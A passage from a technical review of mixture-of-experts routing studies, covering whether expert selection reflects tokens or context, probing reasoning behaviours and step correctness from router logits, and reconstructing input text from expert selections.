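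For that reason, Arnold and colleagues also used Word-in-Context (WiC), a dataset of sentence pairs that share a target word, used in either the same sense or different senses. Routing tended to be more similar when the sense was the same, but the similarity distributions for the two kinds of pairs overlapped, so some words had similar routing despite different meanings. In the encoder, the difference between same-sense and different-sense pairs grew over the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell slightly. It was considerably smaller in the decoder. Words with more dictionary senses didn't show a significantly larger difference.

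Most current language models are decoder-only, and Arnold and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to such models. Word senses are also harder to test in these models, because they process each word using only the words before it. In "the bank of the river", nothing before "bank" indicates which kind of bank it is.

### Word senses in larger models

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, avoided this problem by prompting the model to define the target word in its context and supplying the start of the reply, which ends with the target word. The model has processed the whole sentence by the time it reaches the word in the reply. They ran 1,000 WiC pairs through six decoder-only models: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, two sizes of Mixtral and two Llama 4 models.

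Two random selections can share experts by chance, and this is more likely in a model with few experts. To compare models, Olson and colleagues used the score

(o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

where o is the number of shared experts, k the number selected per token and N the total. The term k²/N is the expected overlap if the router picks experts uniformly at random. The score is 1 for identical selections and averages 0 for random ones. In DeepSeek-R1, which selects 8 of 256 routed experts, the expected overlap is 64/256 = 0.25. Two tokens that share six experts therefore score 5.75/7.75 = 0.74. In Mixtral, with 2 of 8, the expected overlap is 0.5, and one shared expert gives 0.5/1.5 = 0.33. Real routers favour some experts, so the true chance level is higher than the formula assumes, but this should affect same-sense and different-sense pairs about equally.

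In all six models, the overlap was significantly higher for pairs with the same sense, but the average gaps were small, at most about 0.06. In DeepSeek-R1, a gap of that size would mean sharing about half an expert more, out of eight. Even when the senses differed, the overlap was far above chance. Context changes a word's routing, but the word itself has a much larger effect.

The gap was widest in the middle layers, most clearly in DeepSeek-R1. The Llama 4 results were noisy because those models select a single routed expert per token, so two tokens either match completely or not at all. Larger models generally had larger gaps, though the smaller Llama 4 model was an exception. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that they had few models to choose from and that developers don't fully document how the models were trained. The effect of size therefore can't be separated from the effects of other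 differences between the models.

The request for a definition could exaggerate the effect. At the final word, the model is about to write the definition, and the two senses of "carry" need different definitions. The routing may therefore differ because of the upcoming answer, as the findings on OLMoE's later layers suggest, even if both senses would go to the same experts in ordinary sentences. But all the prompts have the same words just before the target, which could make routing more uniform and shrink the gap. Olson and colleagues don't report a control prompt, such as one that ends in the same word but asks how many letters it has, which would make its meaning irrelevant to the answer.

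The sentences can also differ in grammar and topic. In one of the paper's examples, "carry" takes an object (camping gear), while in another it has none (sound carries over water). These differences are probably larger in pairs where the word's sense differs, so they may explain some of the gap. The gap would still be evidence against routing by the token alone, but weaker evidence of routing by meaning.

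In a second experiment, Olson and colleagues replaced one word in a sentence. For instance, they replaced "glorious" in "My last show was glorious!" with either "splendid", which has a similar meaning, or "notable", which doesn't. The similar word shared more experts with the original in all six models. This result is consistent with routing by token alone, because a router that ignored context could still send "glorious" and "splendid" to the same experts wherever they occurred, just as OpenMoE's router grouped "can" with "will".

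### "Apple" and "bank"

Wang and colleagues compared the experts to which gpt-oss-20b routed "apple" in an everyday context and in a coding context. The two sets of experts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. A six-token sentence placed in an everyday context and in a medical context gave similar results.

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) give a more dramatic example in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*. They trained a small model with 1,024 tiny experts per layer, where the router selects four experts at a time, up to three times per layer. For "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank", the two sets of four shared one expert in the first round of selection, one in the second and two in the third (14.3%, 14.3% and 33.3% of the distinct experts used in each round). They conclude that routing is "genuinely semantic".

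One pair of phrases can't support that conclusion. It shows that this model doesn't always send "bank" to the same experts, but it isn't compared with a pair that keeps the same sense, such as "muddy river bank" and "steep river bank". If those phrases also shared only one expert in four, the change in experts couldn't be attributed to meaning. The "apple" example has the same weakness. WiC is more informative because it has many words and includes pairs with the same sense.

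*Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) fixes the token the model is about to write instead of the one it is reading. When a Qwen model was about to write the marker that ends a reply, its routing still indicated which of ten mathematics problems it had been solving. Less than 5% of neighbouring routing records came from a different problem. But the router was processing the token before the marker, which could vary from problem to problem. The result shows that the predicted token doesn't determine the routing, but leaves open whether the current token does.

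### How much the token determines

Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026) give a more precise estimate in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*. They had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which selects 8 of 256 experts, write 851 versions of a sorting function in C from one prompt. They lined up the versions token by token and compared the experts selected at matching positions using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of experts that two selections share divided by the number that appear in either. Random selections would score about 0.016.

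The table shows the results for selected layers, numbered from 0 to 39. Programs have the same logic if they compile to identical assembly code.

| Layer | Same token, same logic | Same token, different logic | Different token, different logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 14 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 38 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
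| Reported mean | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.18 |

For sets of eight, a Jaccard similarity of J corresponds to 16J / (1 + J) shared experts. The same token in programs with different logic therefore shared about 5.2 of its 8 experts, and different tokens shared about 2.4. At layer 20, the similarity for the same token is still more than twice that for different tokens, so the figures don't support Hayashi and colleagues' claim that context dominates in the middle layers. The token matters more than context throughout, although context matters more at layer 20 than in the first layer.

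The overlap between different tokens is also less remarkable than a comparison with random selection suggests, because one expert at layer 14 ran on 67% of all tokens. Two unrelated tokens would share that expert about 45% of the time (0.67²), so it alone adds about 0.45 shared experts on average, compared with a total of 0.25 expected from uniformly random selection.

All these programs perform the same task and follow the same prompt, so their contexts are unusually alike. The same token would probably share fewer experts across unrelated texts. In 20 pairs of programs that were identical up to some point, the similarity for matching tokens was 0.58 just after the programs diverged and 0.29 (about 3.6 shared experts out of 8) after 200 more tokens.

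Lasy and colleagues tried to predict the experts from the token. Their lookup table records which experts most often process each vocabulary item in a training set, and predicts the same experts whenever the item occurs again. A second table uses the current token and the one before it. For comparison, they trained probes on features of the hidden state, which contain information about the context. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. For gpt-oss-20b, the set had 131,072 features, of which up to 128 were active per token.

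They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of predicted selections that are correct with the share of actual selections that the method finds. Guessing four of the 32 experts at random would score about 0.13.

| Prediction from | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.472 | 0.442 | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.369 |
| Current and previous token | 0.535 | 0.511 | 0.356 | 0.406 | 0.411 |
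| Features of the hidden state | 0.569 | 0.702 | 0.730 | 0.439 | 0.789 |

The token predicts its experts much better than chance at every layer, but it leaves much of the routing unexplained in the middle and later layers. At layer 4, two tokens predict the experts almost as well as the features do. The low feature score at layer 16 is probably due to a poor autoencoder, because a probe that used the hidden state's largest raw values instead of the features reached 0.559.

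These scores somewhat understate the token's influence, because the data contained only about a million tokens, roughly five per vocabulary entry, and the table therefore has little data on rare words. The results also vary by model. At layer 11 of OLMoE, the current token alone scores 0.564 and the features score 0.740, so routing in that model depends more on vocabulary.

### One expert for many unrelated topics

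The main aim of Lasy and colleagues was to explain in plain language what each expert responds to. Their method, RouterInterp, works in three steps:

1. For each expert, it picks the 45 features that do most to lift the expert's logit above the threshold for selection.
2. For each feature, it collects passages where the feature is active and the expert runs, and others where the feature is active but the expert doesn't run.
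3. A language model reads these passages and writes a description of when the router selects the expert.

A second language model tested each description by using it to predict whether the expert had run on highlighted tokens in new passages. On gpt-oss-20b, these predictions had an average F1 score of 0.49. Predictions based on a list of the 100 tokens that most often go to the expert scored 0.30, barely above the 0.26 for predicting that the expert always runs. On OLMoE, the score was 0.60 with descriptions and 0.34 with token lists.

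The comparison puts the token statistics at a slight disadvantage, because no language model interpreted the list. When a model summarised the frequent tokens in words, the score on gpt-oss-20b rose to 0.35, and with frequent pairs of tokens it rose to 0.42. The features still scored higher, at 0.49, so descriptions based on tokens miss something about how the router chooses experts. But even the features leave much of the routing unexplained.

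The descriptions often combined unrelated topics, such as medical conditions and electronic components. Lasy and colleagues propose the superposed specialisation hypothesis, which holds that an expert normally specialises in a collection of separate, fine-grained topics instead of one broad domain. They use it to explain their near-null results on the Pile. They expect this kind of specialisation because topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other, and because load balancing over small batches forces the router to spread similar text over many experts.

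As evidence, they took the 20 features that best predicted each expert and sorted them by meaning into about 50 clusters. If each expert had a single domain, its features should fall into one cluster, while 20 unrelated features would fall into about 16.6 on average. The actual average was 11.3 at layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 at layer 15 of OLMoE. Experts are evidently far from having a single topic, but their topics are more closely related than a random set would be. The single-cluster prediction is also strict, since even a coherent subject such as medicine could span several of the 50 clusters. Assigning each feature to only one expert may also have split up groups of related features and made the lists more varied.

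*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports a similar division inside the experts. It compared which neurons were important in different domains, using only token types that occurred in all of them. This left only 6 to 11 types, covering about 9–16% of token positions, but the important neurons for the same tokens still differed between domains. An expert can therefore use different neurons for different domains, which a record of expert selections would not show.

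### Why the studies disagree

Too little training is unlikely to be the main reason OpenMoE's routing ignored context, though Wang and colleagues believe it was the cause. The 8-billion-parameter version trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, and its routing of "ed" and "an" had settled long before training ended. The same paper found equally strong token preferences in DeepSeekMoE, which trained on 2 trillion tokens. The small model that sent "bank" to different experts had seen only 1.64 billion tokens, many of them repeats.

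The quality of the model may matter more than the length of training. OpenMoE scored 49.8% on WiC, where guessing gives 50%. If its hidden states barely distinguished the senses of a word, no router could have distinguished them either. However, two dense models of similar quality also scored about 50%, so the test may be too hard for small models, whatever their hidden states contain.

The number of experts doesn't fully explain the difference either. Switch Transformers with more experts were more sensitive to context, but Olson and colleagues found that word sense affected routing in Mixtral, which has only eight experts per layer. *OpenMoE* also found no clear token preferences in Mixtral, and suggests this is because Mixtral probably started from a dense model that had already learned to use context. If so, models trained from scratch should route by token. But DeepSeek trained R1's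 base model and V2-Lite from scratch, and word sense affected routing in both.

Depth accounts for part of the disagreement, since routing follows the token most closely in the first layers, both in Qwen3.5 and in the "apple" example. Hayashi and colleagues criticise *OpenMoE* for showing only one layer. But that layer was the third of four MoE layers in the 8-billion-parameter model, so it wasn't an early one. *OpenMoE* also reports no significant differences between layers.

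The difference between encoders and decoders is similarly limited. On average, context only weakly affected routing in Arnold's decoders, but it also affects routing in the larger models discussed here, all of which are decoders.

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. *OpenMoE* counted which experts each token went to across all its occurrences, while the later studies compared one occurrence with another. If a token keeps five of its eight experts from one program to the next, a count will show strong preferences for a few experts, and a comparison will show that three of the eight have changed. Both results are correct because the token sets a default choice of experts and the context modifies it, usually more in the middle layers than in the first.

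## Reading a model's reasoning steps from its routing

Avinash's classifier for 80 prompts could not test the token-identity account because it was not compared with a classifier that used the prompts' words. Studies of reasoning models include such comparisons. These models write a long series of intermediate steps, called a trace, before they answer. The same words recur throughout a trace, but their function changes. For example, an equation may be a new result in one place and a repetition in another.

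### Six behaviours in a trace

Wang, Fayyaz and Peng had Qwen3-30B-A3B solve 330 mathematics problems and split its reasoning traces into 78,955 segments, each a sentence or clause. GPT-5.5 read the full traces and assigned each segment one of six behaviours: planning, execution (deriving something new), restatement, recall of a fact, reflection (checking or revising earlier work) and conclusion.

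The researchers gave each token the label of its segment. They then trained a probe to predict this label from the router's 128 logits for the token at one layer, after subtracting the average of those logits from each one. They used 219 problems for training, 49 for choosing the layer and settings, and the other 62 for testing.

They scored the probes by macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the six behaviours, so rare behaviours count as much as common ones. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of predictions that are correct and R is the share of actual cases found. Always guessing the most common behaviour scores only 0.096, because F1 is zero for the other five. F1 for the most common behaviour must therefore be 6 × 0.096 = 0.58, which implies that this guess is right for about 40% of the tokens. Choosing among the six labels at random would score slightly higher, but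 at most 0.17.

| Input to the probe | Numbers per token | Macro-F1, single tokens | Macro-F1, whole segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router logits, one layer | 128 | 0.608 | 0.708 |
| Router logits, nine layers | 1,152 | 0.659 | 0.731 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 2,048 | 0.658 | 0.743 |
| Hidden states, same nine layers, compressed | 1,152 | 0.657 | 0.736 |

The logits of nine neighbouring layers work as well as the best single hidden state for individual tokens, and use about half as many numbers. The hidden state works slightly better for whole segments, where the probe uses the average over each segment's tokens.

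For the last row, Wang and colleagues kept only the 128 directions in which the hidden state varies most at each of the nine layers, chosen without using the router or the labels. The scores were almost the same as with router logits. The router evidently preserves enough of the hidden state to identify the behaviour, but its directions are no better for this than those from a generic compression method.

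### Routing compared with the words

The researchers also trained probes for whole segments on the text alone, and gave every probe the same neighbouring segments as context. The routing probe scored 0.709. A probe on input embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent vocabulary items before the first layer, scored 0.624. A probe on word counts, weighted to emphasise rarer words, scored 0.566, and one on a segment's position in the trace scored 0.124.

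A less prominent result in the paper is better evidence against the token-identity account. The logits of a segment's last token alone scored 0.702, almost as much as the average over all its tokens. They also identified the behaviour better than text probes that had the whole segment and its neighbours. The last token of a sentence or clause is often a punctuation mark, so most of the information must come from the context, as with Li and Zhou's one-word prompt.

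Wang and colleagues also checked whether the probe relied on opening phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me". In segments of at least six tokens, the probe scored 0.626 using the routing of the first five tokens, 0.677 using the routing of the remaining tokens, and 0.693 using the routing of the full segment. The signal therefore continues after the opening. But the opening words were still in the model's input, and attention carries information from them into the hidden states of later tokens, so the later routing may partly reflect those words. To rule this out, the researchers would have to delete the opening words, or block attention to them, and run the model again.

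The labels add further uncertainty because they come from a single language model, GPT-5.5, and the paper reports no check against human judgement. The instructions to GPT-5.5 also list typical phrases for some behaviours, such as "Let's" for planning, which may have made it rely on wording more than a human reader would. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports a human check for a similar scheme with eight reasoning operations. GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 passages, or 76%. Random errors in the labels lower the scores of all probes, but errors that follow wording can raise them, because a probe can learn the same mistakes.

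### Transfer between subjects

A probe trained only on mathematics might have learned patterns specific to mathematical text, so Wang and colleagues collected 330 traces from each of six datasets covering mathematics, code, science, general knowledge and common sense. For each behaviour in each dataset, they found the ten experts per layer whose use during that behaviour rose most above their average for the dataset. Two datasets' lists for the same behaviour typically shared nearly seven of the ten experts, compared with just over three when the researchers shuffled the labels within traces.

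They then took the ten experts from one dataset and ranked the segments of another by how often those experts ran. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random segment with the behaviour ranks above a random segment without it. Ranking by chance would give 0.5. At layer 36, the average AUC was 0.768. Reflection (0.863) and conclusion (0.811) had the highest AUCs, and execution's was much lower (0.631). Execution may transfer less well because algebra and programming have less in common than two expressions of doubt do.

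A trained probe also transferred to other datasets, though its macro-F1 fell from 0.701 on new traces from the same dataset to 0.561 on the others. It used only how often each expert ran at four layers, without any scores, so an observer who saw only expert selections could recognise the behaviours fairly well. These records all come from text the model was generating, so the figures may not hold for routing on a prompt.

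Transfer shows that the probes do not depend entirely on the vocabulary of one subject. They may still depend on words that accompany the behaviour in any subject, since a model may write "Wait" before checking a proof or a program. Wang and colleagues dropped the first five tokens, which reduced the AUC between datasets to 0.722, but they acknowledge that such cues could remain. The paper does not report how well the word-count probe transfers between datasets, which would show how much of the transfer these words explain.

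### Suppressing the experts associated with planning

Wang and colleagues also used these associations to make models stop sooner. Reasoning models often find the answer early and then check it repeatedly. The researchers lowered the router scores of chosen experts so that the router would not select them. They tested this with four models on four benchmarks. Outputs became shorter in all 16 combinations, by a median of 30.4%, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.5 percentage points. Suppressing the same number of random experts made outputs longer in 14 of the 16 combinations.

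In every case, suppressing a set of experts associated with planning worked best on separate development problems. This does not show that any of these experts performs planning. On one benchmark, the intervention in Qwen3 removed 200 experts across the layers at once, and the researchers had selected that set for its effect on length and accuracy. Other experts processed the tokens instead, which also changed the input to every later layer.

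The model still planned under suppression. At 314 points in the traces of a newer Qwen model, the researchers had it continue the same text with and without the suppression, then used keywords to classify the first plan in each continuation. Without suppression, 23 plans moved towards finishing and 23 opened a new line of thought. With suppression, 68 moved towards finishing and 11 opened a new line of thought. Suppressing the experts associated with reflection had a similarly indirect effect. The model voiced fewer doubts but wrote 5% more. Wang and colleagues accept that the associations do not establish what an expert causally controls.

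### Correct and incorrect steps

*RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) separates the information that can be read from a model's routing from the information the model uses. The study used 290 pairs of solutions. In each pair, one solution is correct and the other makes its first error at the step being examined. Each of eight models read the solutions up to that step and judged whether the step was correct. Probes on the router logits of a single layer distinguished correct from incorrect steps with an AUC of 0.80–0.88 across the models.

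The kind of readout made a large difference, as the AUCs for two of the models show.

| Input to the probe | GLM-4.7-Flash | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.865 | 0.881 |
| Router logits | 0.818 | 0.860 |
| Weights of the selected experts | 0.743 | 0.704 |
| Selected experts only | 0.701 | 0.670 |

A classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs in the step reached 0.743. Classifiers that used router logits scored 0.06–0.12 higher in the five models with directly comparable data. Those that used expert selections scored below 0.743 in GLM and gpt-oss-120b, so someone who sees only the selections at one layer might learn less about correctness than someone who counts words.

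In Qwen3-30B-A3B, router logits outperformed word counts by 0.150 in one test. In another test with matched features, word counts scored 0.795 and routing 0.777, a difference within the margin of error. The word counts also covered only the current step, whereas the hidden state used to compute the logits could reflect the problem and all the earlier steps.

Du and colleagues then replaced the router logits for one solution with logits recorded on another, while keeping the text the same. Doing this at every layer shifted the judgement in all nine models they tested, and by more than a random change of equal size did. However, whether the replacement logits came from a correct or an incorrect step made a clear difference in only one model, gpt-oss-20b. When they instead replaced the whole hidden state at a single layer, the source's correctness mattered in eight of the nine. A probe can thus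 read correctness from the routing even in models whose judgement barely depends on the routing for that information.

### Rebuilding 64 readable axes from expert usage

*Beyond the Trace* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a reasoning model's state by its position on 64 axes, called J64, rather than assigning each segment a label. The researchers derived the axes from hidden states, then tried to reconstruct them from routing.

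J64 builds on the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each vocabulary item, the lens gives a direction in the hidden state. Moving the state in that direction makes the model more likely, on average over many texts, to produce that item now or later. A state can therefore score high for "caution" even if the model never writes the word. Gurnee and colleagues consider the lens approximate and incomplete, partly because it covers only concepts that fit in one token.

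Chen and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They sampled 400 hidden states from a model's traces and kept the few hundred lens directions that were most prominent in them.
2. They merged similar directions into 64 families and used each family's weighted average as an axis. Only then did they name the axes, for example "arithmetic" or "constraint".
3. For every attempt at a question, they averaged the model's position on each axis over all tokens.
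4. They summarised the routing of the same attempt by each expert's average weight at three layers, counting zero when the expert did not run. They also included one number per layer for how evenly the router spread its weights. This gave 99 numbers for gpt-oss-20b and 387 for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B-A3B.
5. They fitted a linear model that predicts the 64 axis positions from the routing numbers, and tested it on new questions. They call the reconstruction R64.

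The data came from 120 competition mathematics questions with up to 64 attempts each. Across eight combinations of model and setting, the median correlation between an axis and its reconstruction ranged from 0.69 to 0.86. Of the 64 axes, 26 mark features of the text, such as digits or non-English tokens, rather than reasoning. Some correlation is expected because the axes and the routing are both computed from hidden states.

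Chen and colleagues used three controls to find out where the correlation comes from. The first shuffled the routing records among all attempts, which reduced the correlation to about zero. This rules out an artefact of the fitting method, but the correlation could still come from the text, since shuffling also breaks any link due to the words, the question or the length of the attempt.

The second control removed from each axis everything that a compressed set of word counts and the length of the attempt could predict. Routing explained only 8.2% of the remaining variance at gpt-oss-20b's low reasoning effort and 8.5% at medium. By comparison, a correlation of 0.69 corresponds to about 48% of an axis's total variance. Most of the information in routing about the axes therefore overlaps with word counts and length. If those explained 60% of an axis's variance, for example, routing would add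 about 8% of the remaining 40%, or about 3% of the total.

The 8% could be too low or too high. Chen and colleagues removed the influence of the text from the axes but not from the routing numbers, which tends to make the estimate too low. But compressing the word counts discarded some information, and the counts don't include word order, so some of the 8% may still come from the text.

For the third control, they swapped routing records between attempts at the same question. The explained share of the remaining variance fell to 0.015 and 0.011, so most of the 8% is specific to the attempt rather than the question. But two attempts at one question differ in wording and step order, so the swap cannot show whether routing reflects anything about an attempt that a careful reader of its text would miss.

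Chen and colleagues also predicted whether an attempt would give the correct answer. For gpt-oss-20b, word counts alone gave AUCs of 0.584, 0.586 and 0.730 at low, medium and high effort, and adding R64 raised them by 0.128, 0.129 and 0.093. They point out that the word-count classifier had 3,000 features, against 64 for the axes, implying that this favoured the text. Results for gpt-oss-120b suggest that the larger number of features was a handicap. For that model, word counts alone scored 0.59–0.72 and the J64 axes alone scored 0.76–0.87, but combining the two gave almost no improvement over the counts alone. A classifier that handled its input well would have relied on the axes and ignored the counts, so the classifier's low scores on word counts are poor evidence that the words reveal little.

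Routing and word counts did about equally well on a more practical task, in which classifiers trained on one mathematics benchmark had to pick the best of 64 attempts at questions from another. Averaged over the eight combinations of model and setting, picks based on R64 were correct 68.1% of the time, picks based on word counts 68.0%, and random picks 64.7%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, routing did better than word counts, with 67.8% against 65.3%.

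Chen and colleagues tried to predict an attempt's answer from expert usage over the whole attempt, but did no better than chance (0.493).

### Which text baseline is fair?

The right baseline depends on the claim. For an observer who has only the routing record, the baseline is guessing, and Wang and colleagues' probes do far better. A test of whether routing contains more than token identity should instead use text features that ignore context as the baseline. Wang and colleagues' two text probes use such features, but the comparison is less conclusive than the scores suggest.

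A token's input embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, so averaging the embeddings over a segment gives a weighted sum of word counts and adds no information to them. Input embeddings still scored higher than word counts (0.624 against 0.566), probably because similar words have similar embeddings, which lets a probe generalise from fewer examples. Routing could have the same advantage even if a token's logits never changed with context.

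A direct control would replace each token's logits with the average logits for that vocabulary item, much like the lookup table that Lasy and colleagues built for expert selections. Any advantage of the actual logits over these averages would have to come from context. The last-token result makes such an advantage very likely, but the control would measure its size.

Context-free features are too weak a baseline to test the stronger claim that routing reveals something about the reasoning that the text does not. The routing comes from a large language model that has processed all the preceding text, so a fair baseline would be a strong text encoder, a model trained to represent passages in context, with access to the same text. Such an encoder might well match or beat the routing probes. GPT-5.5 derived the six behaviours from the text, so a sufficiently good reader could recover them without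 routing data. Chen and colleagues leave text baselines that account for word order to future work.

Jeong and colleagues, who probed hidden states instead of routing, used controls of intermediate difficulty. In Qwen3-8B, their probe identified reasoning operations with an AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.849 for the better of two word-count classifiers. The same probe still reached 0.919 on passages that contained words typical of a different operation. Wang and colleagues' data would allow a similar test of routing, because 13% of their execution segments contain an expression of doubt and 29% of their reflection segments do not.

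## Recovering the exact words from expert selections

The most demanding test of what a routing record contains is to reconstruct the text from it. Nuriyev and Kulp tried to do so for gpt-oss-20b using only expert selections. They ran the model on 100 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, in chunks of 32 tokens. Each token's record is 24 unordered sets of four experts, one set per layer. They trained decoders to predict the tokens from these records and tested them on another 10 million tokens from the same collection.

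### Decoding single tokens and whole chunks

The single-token decoder is a small neural network with three layers. It takes the selections of one token and gives a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The chunk decoder is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It takes the selections of all 32 tokens and predicts all the tokens together, so it can use the selections before and after each position.

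| Decoder | Best guess correct | Correct token in top five | Correct token in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | 63.1% | 80.3% | 84.3% |
| Whole chunk | 91.2% | 94.3% | 94.8% |

The chunk decoder gets 2.8 tokens wrong per chunk on average, and the single-token decoder gets 11.8 wrong. If the chunk decoder's errors were independent, only about 5% of chunks would have no errors. Errors probably cluster in difficult passages, which would make the true share higher.

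The 63.1% accuracy fits better with the evidence that context changes some of a token's experts than with the token-identity account. If token identity alone determined the routing, every occurrence of a token would have the same record, and a decoder could memorise the records. It would fail only on tokens that were absent from its training data or that shared all 24 selections with another token. Some of the actual errors may be due to the decoder itself, although Nuriyev and Kulp found that networks with more than six layers did worse.

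### What the neighbouring tokens add

The chunk decoder's advantage of 28 percentage points has two likely sources. One is the routing of neighbouring tokens, since a token can affect the selections of those after it. If a token's own selections fit "king" and "queen" equally well, the selections for "throne" a few words later may still depend slightly on which word came before, and the decoder can use that difference.

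The other source is the decoder's knowledge of what people are likely to write. Nuriyev and Kulp trained it on tokens in their natural order, so it could learn which words tend to occur together. By Bayes' rule,

P(text | record) ∝ P(record | text) × P(text)

so a good decoder weighs how well a text fits the record against how likely the text is in the first place. Suppose a token's selections fit "from" and "form" equally well, and the preceding word is clearly "away". If "away from" is 99 times as common as "away form", the probability of "from" is 99%, although nothing in that token's routing favours it.

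The experiment doesn't separate these two sources, and the decoders also differ in size and design. But a language model that chose the most plausible word from the single-token decoder's ten best guesses could reach at most 84.3%, so the other 7 points must come from words further down the list or from the neighbours' routing. A cleaner test would use random sequences of tokens, where knowledge of English wouldn't help.

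Knowledge of likely text also helps little in recovering strings that are hard to predict, such as passwords. OpenWebText contains passwords and access keys, but Nuriyev and Kulp don't report accuracy on them separately.

### How much information the selections carry

The counting bound for gpt-oss-20b was 363 bits per token. To measure how varied the selections actually are, Nuriyev and Kulp estimated the entropy at each layer,

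H(ℓ) = −Σ p(S) log₂ p(S)

where p(S) is the share of tokens for which layer ℓ selected the set of experts S. Four equally common selections have an entropy of 2 bits. If one of the four accounts for 97% of tokens and the others for 1% each, the entropy is only 0.24 bits.

The entropies of the 24 layers add up to 206 bits, an average of 8.6 bits per layer out of a maximum of 15.1. A typical layer's selections are about as varied as if 380 of the 35,960 possible selections were used equally often.

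The sum is an upper bound on the entropy of the whole record because it counts information that layers share more than once. For two layers,

H(1, 2) = H(1) + H(2) − I(1; 2)

where I(1; 2), the mutual information, is the overlap between them. If two layers had 8 bits each and one always determined the other, the sum would be 16 bits but the pair would contain only 8. Nuriyev and Kulp found less overlap between the middle layers, particularly around layer 11, and the layers before and after them. They use these estimates mainly for qualitative comparison. There are 1.3 billion possible pairs of selections for any two layers, far more than the data could cover.

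The 206-bit sum is nearly 12 times the 17.6 bits needed to identify one of 201,088 equally likely tokens. Real text takes fewer bits per token because some tokens are much more common than others. Like the counting bound, the sum does not measure information about token identity, because entropy reflects variation from any cause. Ye and colleagues place most of the information about token identity in the router-blind part of the hidden state.

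The decoders' accuracy is better evidence. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that if a decoder's error rate is e and the vocabulary has V entries, the average uncertainty left about a token is at most

−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) + e log₂(V − 1)

bits. For the single-token decoder, with e = 0.369, this comes to about 7.5 bits. For the chunk decoder, with e = 0.088, it is 2.0 bits. The selections for a chunk therefore leave very little doubt about its words, although some of this certainty comes from the predictability of English.

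### Noise, training data and untested cases

Nuriyev and Kulp also replaced a proportion of the recorded experts with random ones. Accuracy fell as the proportion rose, but reconstruction remained possible. Each token's record lists 96 experts, so with 10% noise about ten would be wrong. The decoder can tolerate some errors because selections at many layers provide evidence about the same token. Nuriyev and Kulp don't say whether they trained the decoder on noisy records, which would probably have made it more robust.

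Accuracy declined gradually as the training data shrank, so a decoder trained on far fewer than 100 million tokens would still recover part of a text. Even the full set provides only about 500 examples per vocabulary entry on average, and most entries have far fewer because common words take up much of the text.

The overall accuracy of 91.2% depends mostly on common tokens, so Nuriyev and Kulp also plotted accuracy against token frequency. Suppose 5% of the tokens in a text are rare and the decoder recovers only a fifth of them. It could still reach 91.2% by recovering 95% of the others. Names and technical terms are often rare, and they can matter more to the content of a text than common words do.

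Nuriyev and Kulp ran their decoder on 32-token chunks and did not systematically measure how accuracy changes over hundreds or thousands of tokens. Longer texts provide more evidence, but each token's routing then depends on more context that the decoder has to work out. The main results also use all 24 layers, and measuring accuracy with only some of them would require training new decoders. The researchers also did not test whether a decoder trained on one model works on another. It probably wouldn't work directly, because the same expert number doesn't mean the same thing in different models.

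### Why hidden states are invertible but selections may not be

For hidden states, recovery of the exact text has a theoretical guarantee. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, with probability one, different prompts never produce the same final hidden state at the last token. The proof has four steps:

1. For any two prompts, the distance between their hidden states is a function of the model's weights.
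2. If every component of the model is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, this distance is zero either for all possible weights or only for a set of weights with no volume, as a line has no area.
3. Some choice of weights separates the two prompts, which rules out the first option. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of making the prompts collide.
4. A training step can bend and stretch the space of weights, but it cannot squeeze a region that has volume into a set that has none. Training therefore does not create collisions either.

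They then compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt one token at a time, trying vocabulary items until the resulting hidden state matches the recorded one. For 100 prompts of 20 tokens in the small model GPT-2, it recovered every token, taking 28 seconds on average. The algorithm needs the hidden state at every position. In principle the hidden state at the last position is enough, but *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that a guarantee of only one correct answer does not provide an efficient way to compute it.

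The guarantee does not extend to expert selections, because top-k selection is not smooth. The selection stays the same throughout a region of hidden states and changes abruptly at the boundary. If a router chooses one of two experts, logits of (2, 1) and (2.3, 0.9) both select the first, and they still do if we change the router's weights slightly. Choosing the weights at random therefore no longer rules out collisions.

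Some different texts must produce the same expert selections at their last token, because those selections can take at most 2³⁶³ values and there are about 2³⁷⁰ sequences of 21 tokens. The full record of selections across all tokens grows with the text, so this counting argument does not rule out a unique record for every text, but no theorem guarantees one. The 91.2% is an empirical result about ordinary web text.

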